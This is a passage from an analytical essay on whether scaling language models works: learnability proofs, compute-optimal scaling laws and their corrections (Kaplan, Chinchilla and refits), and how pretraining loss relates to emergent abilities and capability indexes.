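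Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something stronger. LeCun's argument is one of them. The universal approximation theorems imply that a big enough network could represent a model of the world, so the dispute must be about whether it can learn one from text.

This result partly reflects a decision Guerzhoy made in advance. When a sceptic says that language models lack some mechanism, he treats it by default as a claim about learning. Another reader might sort some of the same arguments differently, and Guerzhoy himself says Gary Marcus's argument about symbolic reasoning could be classified in two ways. But the decision is sensible, because a prediction such as "no language model will learn this from a trillion words" is easier to test than a claim such as "language models have no model of the world".

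He also argues against sceptics who think human-level language is too hard for any computer. People are physical systems, and a physical process on Earth produced them. If producing such creatures is an intractable problem, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here or P = NP, which most theorists think is false. He considers it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP. The argument is weaker than it looks, because intractability is about how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and evolution had to solve the problem at only one size, with a whole planet and several billion years to do it. So human beings are good evidence that a solution exists, but weak evidence that anyone can find it by training on text with the resources available.

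### A claimed proof that learning can't work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) base a learnability argument on a theorem meant to prove that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from examples. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

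Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and the examples come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that acts like a person slightly more often than chance would:

$$p \;\ge\; c + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the program does something a person might do in the situation it faces, $c$ is the probability of managing this by picking a behaviour at random, and $n$ is the length of the situation's description. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, though no faster than 1 over some power of $n$. This is a very weak requirement. With two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and a margin of $1/n^2$, a program facing situations 100 bits long passes if it picks the human-like one 50.01% of the time. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every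 time.

The proof depends on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples with yes-or-no labels and must say whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver is promised that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, on standard assumptions, no efficient method can always give the right answer.

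Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently by giving it the puzzle's examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise nothing could have beaten chance. If several attempts all failed, a perfect program probably doesn't exist, because her method would otherwise have found something better than guessing. Such an efficient solution would contradict Hirahara's result, so she has no such method.

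Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", which may look human but will behave differently from people in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the argument changes the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ partway through. $\mathcal{D}$ is introduced as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, so there is no reason to expect it to work on the puzzle's examples, which have nothing to do with people. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn from every such distribution, and computer scientists have known roughly that since the 1980s.

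Guerzhoy shows that the argument proves too much, because nothing in it depends on what the examples are about. It would apply equally well to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, and to the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above 128 on a scale of 255. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a logic puzzle is hard because the general problem is. Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions is very hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two of the values. To show that a particular problem is hard, one has to use facts about that problem.

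Human behaviour might be varied enough to count as nearly arbitrary, because people can carry out algorithms. The examples could then include the outputs of any program, some of which are impossible to predict without a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and need pen and paper for anything long. Learning gets much easier if the examples include what they write down, and leaving it out makes the problem artificial, like predicting coded messages while someone hides the code. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than ones they already know or slight variations on them. None of this proves that human behaviour is learnable, and he doesn't claim that it does, but a repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour exactly and show that no learner's built-in tendencies happen to suit it.

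Van Rooij and her colleagues consider it significant that their proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. This restriction doesn't help much, because it still admits countless distributions that no human would ever produce. In 2026 van Rooij repeated the conclusion in Radboud University's announcement of a new paper with Guest, but she didn't answer this objection there. Unless someone answers it, the theorem gives no reason to doubt scaling. The theorem does count against the view that success is guaranteed for every learning problem. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

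### How computability theory misled people about AI

A correct theorem had led people to the wrong conclusion about machines before. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leave some truths unprovable. Penrose and others concluded that mathematicians, who can apparently see such truths, must be doing something that no computer can do. Wyeth thinks AI's results in mathematics have made it fairly clear that this way of thinking was mistaken, and asks how such deep theorems could have been so misleading.

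His answer is that the theorems were about a different sort of machine, which logicians pictured as a fixed program working alone and printing its results on a tape. People, by contrast, go out into the world and learn, and what they learn affects which axioms they try. Engineers can also connect a computer to the world, or to an internet's worth of text.

He considers whether the logicians' mistake was to think of inputs as small and tidy, but decides this isn't quite right, because a universal Turing machine takes a whole program as its input. He prefers the explanation that they didn't study learning, or more generally algorithms that sometimes fail. A classical algorithm has to be right every time, while a learning system is usually right but can fail when its data are misleading. He concludes that people should have suspected that "limitations revealed by recursion theory might be limitations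 of recursion theory".

This is a little unfair as history. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent, and in 1950 he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. Computer scientists were studying algorithms that make random choices by the 1970s. So the ideas were available, and the people who applied Gödel's theorem to machines that don't meet its conditions are mostly to blame. But Wyeth seems right that the mistake was tempting because, when the only exact theory of machines is about infallible ones, it is easy to forget that machines can be fallible.

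He also argues that a trained network is more like an enormous circuit than a Turing machine. A Turing machine has one finite table for inputs of every length, whereas a circuit handles inputs of one fixed size. No Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. But there are only finitely many programs of 1,000 bits, and each either stops or doesn't, so some circuit gives the right answer for all of them, though nobody knows how to find it.

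## What training-loss curves can and cannot test

Developers have no theorem for predicting how much a network will learn from a given amount of text, so they train models of several sizes and fit a curve to the losses. These experiments test the claim about loss more directly than they test any other part of the scaling hypothesis.

### The price of halving the loss

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the lowest loss that each amount of compute could buy, and fitted a simple power law:

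$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute, and $C_c$ is a constant that sets the height of the curve. The exponent, 0.050, sets how fast the loss falls. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply the compute by

$$2^{1/0.050} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

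If loss falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, a laboratory that spent $1,000 on a training run would have to spend about a billion dollars to halve its loss. The compute required is very sensitive to the exponent. At 0.055, halving the loss takes about 300,000 times the compute, and at 0.045 it takes nearly 5 million times.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such curves are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On the 2020 curve, an increase of that size lowers the loss by only 19%. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, on the estimate Ord uses. But he argues that they don't change the slope, so halving the loss again still takes a million times as much compute. He thinks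 companies kept paying because they had a lot of room to increase their spending, and because a system that could replace much of human labour would be worth paying an enormous amount for.

Ord is right about the cost, which matters for the sufficiency claim because that claim covers only scales people can afford. High cost doesn't count against the loss claim, since a curve can be accurate even if the improvements it describes are very poor value for money.

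### Advice that failed

A developer can spend a fixed amount of compute on a large model that reads little text or a smaller one that reads more. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a token is one of the word fragments that models read), so

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations.

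In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. According to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, who later investigated the result, the best model size in that work grew as compute to the power 0.73. At that rate, a developer with a thousand times the compute should make the model about 155 times bigger and train it on only 6.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the power at about 0.5, so for the same increase in compute, model size and text should each grow about 32 times.

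DeepMind then tested the new advice. It had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With similar compute, it trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was much too small by the 2020 rule, but it beat Gopher across the board, according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an essay on the history of these corrections.

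The prediction based on the 2020 advice failed. The loss claim survived because both teams found that loss falls smoothly with scale, and they disagreed only about how best to divide a budget. Philosophers tend to distrust a hypothesis that survives by revision, but this revision could also have been proved wrong. It implied that a particular model would beat a rival four times its size, and DeepMind might have found that it didn't.

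### Why the first advice was wrong

Two blog posts from the summer of 2026 returned to the question of why the two teams' results differed. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026) treats scaling laws mainly as a guide to dividing compute between model size and data. She discusses the leading explanation, that the teams counted parameters differently.

Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers and make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that with 100 times the compute, the best model size grows from 20 million parameters to 200 million. That is a tenfold increase, so size grows as compute to the power 0.5. If embeddings account for 15 million parameters in the first model and 50 million in the second, leaving them out gives growth from 5 million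 to 150 million. That is a thirtyfold increase, and the power appears to be 0.74. Leaving out embeddings in small experiments can therefore turn one rule into the other.

In *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimising language models at OpenAI when the 2020 paper came out, blames a bug. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported his argument under the sensational headline *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. Kaplan's team gave every model about 130 billion tokens, which was plenty for the small ones and too few for the large ones. They also used a schedule that shrank the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, almost to zero by the end of the run. Progress flattens as the adjustments shrink, so the models looked as if they had learned all they could. The 2020 paper reported that the schedule hardly affected the results. Almeida says this was true under the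 fixed token limit but not with unlimited data, the case the law was supposed to describe.

DeepMind had suspected the schedule too. But Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that even a constant learning rate reproduces the Chinchilla result. They traced the discrepancy to three other causes. Kaplan's team had left the output layer out of its count of compute, given small models too long a warm-up (the early period in which the learning rate rises), and not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. With these corrected, the 2020 method leads to nearly the same recommendation as Chinchilla.

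The replications therefore favour the counting explanation over the schedule explanation, though counting doesn't explain everything. Almeida still seems right that people should have caught the mistakes in the 2020 work sooner. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* notes that he admits missing the problem himself and asks only for a corrective note on the paper. It is reassuring for the loss claim that researchers could recover the later result by finding and fixing specific errors, without having to invent an excuse for the old one.

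### A floor and two fits of the same runs

The 2020 law has an obvious flaw, which is that the loss goes to zero if compute grows without limit. Real text isn't fully predictable. Nobody can be sure what name comes after "They called the baby", however much they have read. Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula that allows for this:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ and $D$ are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if the model and the data were both unlimited.

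Researchers can't measure $E$ directly, so they estimate it by extending the loss curve to infinity. This estimate therefore includes both the real unpredictability of text and anything this recipe could never learn, and the curve doesn't show how much comes from each.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 training runs, with models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they read the losses of 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published graph. They got quite different constants:

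| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

For a model inside the range of the experiments, this hardly matters. Take a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. On the original constants, the terms are 1.693 + 0.360 + 0.477, which add up to 2.531 after rounding the exact values. On the refit they are 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or 2.530. The gap opens up as the models grow, here with 20 tokens per parameter throughout:

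| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, original constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.744 | 1.844 |

The difference of 0.1 matters because the original constants predict a loss of 1.744 for the largest model, which is below the refit's floor of 1.817. If the refit is right, no amount of compute can bring the loss down to 1.744. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.817 at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, only about 50 times Chinchilla's compute.

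The floor also changes the calculation about halving. On the refit, a model with a loss of 2.53 can never reach half of that, because half of that is below the floor. It can halve its distance from the floor with about 50 times the compute, whereas halving the whole loss on the 2020 curve takes a million times. So a statement about how fast loss falls means little unless it specifies whether the floor is included.

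Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons for the discrepancy, and Hoffmann's team confirmed the more serious one. The team's fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The early stop also explains some suspiciously precise results. The paper put one quantity between 0.454 and 0.455, a range that would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

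The error also affected the advice on how to split compute between parameters and tokens. Adding 1% to the parameters takes as much compute as adding 1% to the tokens, so at the best split both should lower the loss equally. With the refitted constants, either change would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.00028, so its split is close to the best. With the original constants, the extra tokens would lower the loss by 0.00041 and the extra parameters by 0.00029, and the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had used 20, which its two other estimation methods supported. Correcting the error brought the third method into agreement with them.

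Developers have since moved a long way from 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. With the refitted constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.02 for this split and about 1.97 for the best split of the same compute. But the best split needs a model nearly ten times as large, which costs nearly ten times as much to run for every word it writes. With enough users, the smaller model is cheaper overall. Developers now want to minimise the combined cost of training and running the model, which doesn't change the formula for loss.

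### More than one curve fits

Even without a mistake like the early stop, researchers can reach very different forecasts. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard fitting method to each of four sets of real training runs, then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. It extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

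Some of this spread came from poor searching, because the standard method had missed the best fit by between 2% and 180%. Better searching doesn't always remove it. On a set of artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from nearly equal fits, and they provide an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the full range. This seems clearly better than publishing one curve, but it also makes the loss claim harder to refute, because a large model's loss would have to fall outside the whole range.

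A scaling law's recommended split of compute between parameters and data is more stable than its forecast of loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* deliberately distorted the model sizes behind the fit in four ways. Some distortions made the best ratio of tokens to parameters drift with scale, but the main advice held up under fairly large errors. A developer can therefore have good reason to trust a scaling law's advice on how to divide a compute budget, but much less reason to trust its forecast of the loss at a budget 300 times larger.

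All these fits also assume that the formula has the right form. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed scaling-law research in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. Some researchers raise the sum of the two shrinking terms to a further power. In 2022, Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a "broken" scaling law that joins several power laws with smooth bends. It can describe curves that no single power law fits, but each bend adds three constants, and the earlier data may not reveal a later bend. A formula with enough bends can fit almost any past results, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will predict new ones.

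A law that covers more kinds of measurement is easier to falsify. In *Universal scaling law*, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose a single framework that describes losses, test scores and the overall size of the weights, at every scale and throughout training. They report that it works across different architectures, training settings and kinds of data. If so, developers can compare a large run with the forecast within days of starting it, without waiting for the final loss.

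### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes a supply of new text. If a developer has only 5 trillion tokens, the data term stops shrinking once the model has trained on all of them. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 250 billion parameters, with no use for more compute. The developer can train on the same text several times, but the model then starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text.

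Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, add two terms for this situation:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}} + H - G$$

$U$ is the number of different tokens, and $R$ is how many times the model reads them. $H$ is the harm from memorising, which is zero when the model reads everything once and grows with repetition and model size. $G$ is the benefit of combining the predictions of several separate models, which is zero when there is only one. Both $H$ and $G$ have their own formulas, with further constants.

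With older training methods, loss on a fixed set of text eventually rose as compute increased. Vegesna and colleagues kept it falling by combining models and using much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero and discourages memorising. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, their formula gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule, or nearly 2 quadrillion across the combined models.

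The experiments are useful, but that recommendation extrapolates very far beyond them. The rule for choosing training settings still gave near-optimal settings at 16 times the compute of the runs it was based on, but that is far below 10²⁹ operations. The full formula also has fourteen constants. If five constants can leave the forecast uncertain by a factor of 100, fourteen are unlikely to make it precise.

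### Why loss might follow a power law

A good theory of why the curves have this shape would give people a reason to extend them that doesn't depend on the fit. Eric Michaud and colleagues start from the text. Suppose that a model learns patterns in order of how common they are, and that the $k$th most common pattern is worth an amount of loss proportional to $1/k^{1+\alpha}$. Once the model has learned the first $n$ patterns, the loss that remains is

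$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+\alpha}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}$$

which is a power law in $n$. On this account, the curve continues for as long as rarer patterns keep turning up at the same rate, and for as long as the model has room and data to learn them.

*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (Liu, 2026) explains loss by the structure of the network. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The model has to track many more features of the text than the list has numbers, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Liu argues that the loss from this interference is inversely proportional to the width, and that another part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers, because the layers mostly reduce error by averaging.

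We can test this against the fits. The number of parameters grows roughly as the number of layers times the square of the width. If developers increase both in proportion, parameters grow as the cube of the width, so the loss from a limited model size should fall as $1/N^{1/3}$. The refit's exponent is 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02, which is consistent with a third. This agreement is encouraging, but less impressive than a successful forecast because the published exponents were already known.

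The two theories could both be true, since one is mainly about text and the other about networks. But they imply different reasons for the curve to end, and its shape so far is compatible with both.

### What a bend in the curve would refute

On the usual logarithmic graph, a simple power law is a straight line, but the formula with a floor gives a line that flattens as the other two terms shrink and the loss approaches $E$. A bend is therefore not necessarily a sign that scaling is failing. Ord points out that the Chinchilla curve for loss against compute is already visibly not straight. This flattening is evidence against the 2020 law, which has no floor, but it is what the later formula implies.

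A proper test compares a large model's loss with a forecast that developers made from smaller models. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The actual loss was close to the prediction. This is much better evidence for the loss claim than a curve fitted to existing results, although it covers only one training recipe over one range of compute.

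If a future model's loss comes out well above every reasonable forecast, researchers should first suspect the training run. Developers have to adjust settings such as the learning rate as models grow, and bad choices can look like a limit of scale. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics* (2025) offers a way to check. When the loss curves of well-trained models of different sizes are rescaled to end at the same point, they match almost exactly, but the match breaks down if the settings scale badly. The cause could also be a software error, since one that barely affects small models can ruin a large one. Repeated or poorer text could raise the loss too, which would be a problem with data supply more than with model size.

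The bend would refute the loss claim for that recipe only if several competent teams ruled out these causes. Even then, a different recipe might keep improving, as happened when Vegesna and colleagues changed the training method for repeated text. The open-ended sufficiency claim would survive but become less plausible, because the curves' smooth record is one of the main reasons people expect a bigger run to help.

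People who publicly announce that progress has stopped have rarely compared a model's loss with a forecast. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, recalls that the critic Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that news reports revived the idea in late 2024. Disappointment with a new model may be justified, but it doesn't test the loss claim without that comparison.

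An unbroken curve can also hide a failure, because loss is an average over all the test text. Suppose mathematics makes up 1% of that text and starts with the same loss as the rest. If the loss on mathematics stopped falling while the loss on everything else fell by 5%, the average would still fall by 4.95%. The difference would be too small to notice on the curve, so developers have to measure the loss on mathematics separately and test whether the model can solve mathematics problems.

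## From lower loss to new abilities

A developer who can forecast a model's loss doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. The ability claim is that lower loss brings new and more general abilities. Researchers usually test it by giving the same exam to models of different sizes and comparing their scores.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and his colleagues collected cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, because extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters. In another test, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters,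 scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture was partly responsible. Google's PaLM, with a similar architecture and 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

These cases encourage people who expect scaling to work, because they make one model's failure at a task weak evidence that the next model will fail. They also make the ability claim harder to test, because if small models show no sign of an ability, their failures can't count against the claim that larger models will have it.

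In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, and the test gives credit only if all 20 are right. If the model has the same chance $p$ of getting each token right, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is $p^{20}$.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
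|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.97 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A smooth rise from 0.90 to 0.99 per token takes the score from about 12% to about 82%. A researcher who plots only whole answers will see almost nothing for a long time and then a steep climb. The loss on each token is $L = -\ln p$, so for an answer of $n$ tokens

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^n = e^{-nL}$$

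If the loss on these answers falls along a predictable curve, the jump is predictable too.

Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. Performance improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits instead of marking each sum right or wrong. Larger sets of questions also showed that some small models did better than chance. With only 100 questions, a model that gets one in a thousand right will usually score zero. In the BIG-Bench collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The researchers also produced apparently sudden abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

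The objection is good, but it weakens the claim that jumps are unpredictable more than the claim that they happen. Users often care about the all-or-nothing score, because a payment goes to the wrong person if the model gets even one digit of the account number wrong. The smooth rise is also larger than it looks, since going from 0.90 to 0.99 accuracy means making a tenth as many errors. And the researchers chose the smoother scores after they knew which abilities had appeared.

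Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at many points during training. On several exams the models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved, even under a smooth score. Models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss. This is some of the most direct evidence for the ability claim, because loss predicted the score better than size did, though all the models came from one training recipe.

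### Forecasting a test score

Researchers often forecast a large model's test score in two steps. They use small models to forecast the large model's loss on the correct answers, then fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. One team did this for two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using small models that took about 1% as much compute to train. On four of eight tests, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On the other four, they were off by an average of 6.9 points, and scores on those tests also fluctuated widely from one stage of training to the next.

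The weak step is usually the conversion from loss to accuracy. Other experiments have found that a model's loss on its training text predicts its loss on quite different text, even at 20 times the compute of the runs used for the fit. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is harder to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 8%, and a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. Some of the researchers who made the metric objection later identified these shifts among wrong answers as a main reason benchmark scores are hard to forecast.

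A 2025 review by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho suggests that the successes are not typical. They reanalyzed published data and found that test scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

Forecasters can also predict abilities without using loss. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, and others used an intermediate measure, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would fix 87% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, fixed about 81%. The forecast was fairly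 close, but it relied on the trend over time, so it is not evidence that loss determines ability.

### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Outsiders knew very little about the loss of the leading models until late 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He thinks the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

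His figures are for log-perplexity, which is the usual loss calculated with natural logarithms (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). If the loss is $L$, the model typically gave the token that came next a probability of $e^{-L}$. The losses below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
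|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

On this scale, the difference between GPT-4 and a model that does original mathematics looks small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a fair complaint about the ability claim, and it also applies to Pachocki's expectation for a loss of about 0.7, since almost any impressive new ability could count as transformative.

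The curve also bends sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They wrote the analysis with Tom Cunningham for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The bend is weak evidence about scaling laws, because OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, and without it nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change came from scale. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

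There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of code from its own codebase, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, because recent models train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the results were closely correlated. This provides some reassurance, but the evidence is about other companies' models.

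### Loss and ability have moved separately

According to Mowshowitz, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the models went from unreliable arithmetic to a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. So new abilities didn't require a large fall in pretraining loss.

Anthropic's experience was partly similar. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve twelve days after Pachocki's. He wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved ability but left loss almost unchanged, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. He measured the gains partly by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Anthropic's loss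 also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies tested on different text, so their loss levels are not comparable.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching change in ECI or in its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token without intermediate steps. In the tests behind the capability indexes, a model can write out many such steps before it answers, so one that uses them well can score well without being especially good at next-token prediction. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of output tokens before 2026 and mainly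 in next-token prediction afterwards, their abilities could have grown steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it seems plausible, since it also explains the years when loss was nearly flat.

Ivanov estimated how much of the gain in ability goes with lower loss. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation of the form

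$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI. With loss held fixed, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind. So roughly half the progress happened without improvement in the underlying loss. The estimate comes from few models, and the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, but it fits what Kaplan says about reinforcement learning. It also matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits tied to loss.

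Among models that have had similar later training, lower loss seems to go with greater ability. But people can't infer a finished model's abilities from its pretraining loss, and they can't yet predict which new abilities a given fall in loss will bring.

### How the capabilities index works

Epoch AI builds ECI with a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

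$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If $\alpha_b = 1$, a model that scores 88% must be 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% must be 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the known scores.

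This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both tests. The data cover about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but a typical model has results for only a minority of the benchmarks, so the published scores come with a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

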